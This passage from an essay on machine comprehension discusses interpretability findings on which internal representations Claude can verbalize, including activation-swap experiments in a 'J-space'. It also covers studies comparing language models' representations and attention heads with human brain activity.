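Their definition is generous, however. Under it, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from sound mechanisms that the case has correctly activated. Even a pocket calculator meets that condition for every sum. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that the calculator's understanding covers one narrow task, but then a calculator differs from a mathematician mostly in how many tasks its understanding covers and how well they are connected. The distinction between depth and hold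 could also be used to excuse every failure. Researchers who claim that a model has an unused ability should be able to find the mechanism or bring out the ability with a modest change, as they did with the brackets.

On this view, one success or failure reveals little, but a well-designed series of tests can still reveal a good deal. Queloz and Beckmann themselves recommend testing models on new and altered cases, and comparing a model's explanations with its behaviour. The evidence for competing mechanisms comes mostly from models far smaller and older than those of 2026, so it is uncertain how far it applies to the latest systems.

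### Content a model can put into words

Claude's false account of how it adds numbers raises the question of what a model can correctly report about its own activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal content that a model is ready to put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

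Gurnee and colleagues used slopes, as gradient descent does, but theirs describe the effect of changing the model's activity instead of its weights. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the words the model might produce at that point or later. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts to separate a general readiness to mention something from the effects of one context. This gave each word in the vocabulary a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use it. They call the space formed by combinations of a few of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of slopes.

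In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strong. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "soccer" and "rugby" patterns and left all other activity unchanged. Claude then named rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers acknowledge that this result is partly built in, because they chose the patterns for their effect on words. They therefore recorded Claude's full representation of each concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the inside part succeeded on 59% of trials and swapping the outside part on 5%. When the researchers also stopped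 the concept from re-entering the J-space, the success rate for the outside part fell to zero.

Claude also uses these internal representations in reasoning it does not write out. To give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it first has to identify a spider. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four different questions, including the capital, which became Beijing, and the currency, which became the yuan. This is good evidence that Claude represents the country as a concept with several known relations, because a single association between words could not have produced all four answers.

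Most of what Claude does doesn't depend on the contents of the J-space. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in perfect Spanish.

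This experiment separates two ways of having a piece of information. One lets Claude carry on a practised skill, and the other lets it name the information or use it for something new. The second is closer to comprehension, which requires a grasp one can use. Competence without comprehension may therefore describe only some of a model's activity, so applying the phrase to a whole model is misleading.

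Being able to report content is different from knowing how one arrived at it. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out, while copying an unrelated sentence, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became strong. A person doing the same calculation can report the nine on the way to seven, but not how she retrieved it. So a model could report its intermediate results accurately and still misdescribe the process that connects them, as Claude did when it explained its addition.

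Gurnee and colleagues named their finding after global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They point out that the brain's workspace depends on signals travelling back and forth, while a transformer passes activity through its layers in one direction. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Their method captures only concepts that a single token can name, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

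### Comparisons with brains

Researchers have also compared language models with the human brain, the best-known system that comprehends language. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) scanned the brains of 30 people as each read 108 sentences, then compared the recorded activity with the internal activity of eight language models. Some sentences used almost the same words but reversed who did what to whom, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

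The models matched the brain poorly overall. They did better than a method that ignored word order, but worse than one that explicitly recorded each word's role. The news site Infobae reports that all eight models treated role-reversed sentences as more alike than people did. Fodor and colleagues concluded that the results cast doubt on whether such models represent sentence meaning as people do. *eLife*, the journal that published the work, called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

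A model whose representations of these two sentences are very similar may still encode who bit whom. Suppose it represents the first as (3, 1) and the second as (3, −1), where the first number records the words and the second the roles. A standard measure of similarity, on which 1 means the same direction, gives (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. But a later layer that uses only the second number can distinguish the sentences every time. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small part of Claude's activity largely determined its reports, so a comparison of overall activity can miss the part that matters. The study shows a difference in how models represent sentences by default. As Infobae notes, it doesn't rule out that they can identify a sentence's structure when asked.

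Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested whether the brain-like parts of a model are the parts that solve the task. People and 17 language models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, completed sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select information from earlier tokens. They used scalp electrodes to measure how much the brain's responses differed between each pair of the eight sequence types. They then scored each head by how closely its pattern of differences matched the brain's.

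They also measured how much each head helped the model. They scrambled a sequence, inserted the head's usual output for intact sequences, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. The two scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017.

The researchers then removed heads in order of their scores and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number at random. Removing the most helpful heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal did, and removing the most brain-like heads lowered it by up to 12.8 points more. Part of that gap is expected, because the researchers had selected the helpful heads for their effect on answers. A fairer comparison is with heads selected for representing the abstract pattern, whether it appeared in English words, German words or symbols. Removing those lowered accuracy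 by up to 20.7 points. The brain-like heads still mattered somewhat, since removing them lowered accuracy more than random removal did in 15 of the 17 models.

One common kind of attention head focused on the odd item out, such as the B in AAABAAA, which is also where people tended to look. Removing these heads did less damage on average than removing random ones. Pinier and colleagues concluded that a model's similarity to the brain mainly reflects how it reads the sequence, and only weakly how it solves the problem. The brain signals they used may also have reflected looking more than solving, in which case a head that matched them would not resemble the part of human thought that solves the problem.

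Resembling a brain is not enough for comprehension. A system could resemble a brain in how it controls breathing or directs the eyes and still understand nothing. Even if a system closely matches a brain during a task that requires comprehension, the match may come from a part of the system that contributes nothing to the answer.

Likeness to the brain isn't necessary for understanding either. None of the accounts of understanding based on abilities, interventions or unification mentions neurons. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that had no human brain. If it had explained how to fight off a bear and why the method works, nobody would have needed a brain scan to credit it with some understanding of bears. Brains could matter more if understanding requires experience and experience depends on biology, but neither study tested that.

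A difference between a model and the brain can suggest where to look for mistakes. If a model represents "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" in nearly the same way, researchers have reason to test whether it confuses who bit whom in longer sentences. The result would be direct evidence about comprehension.
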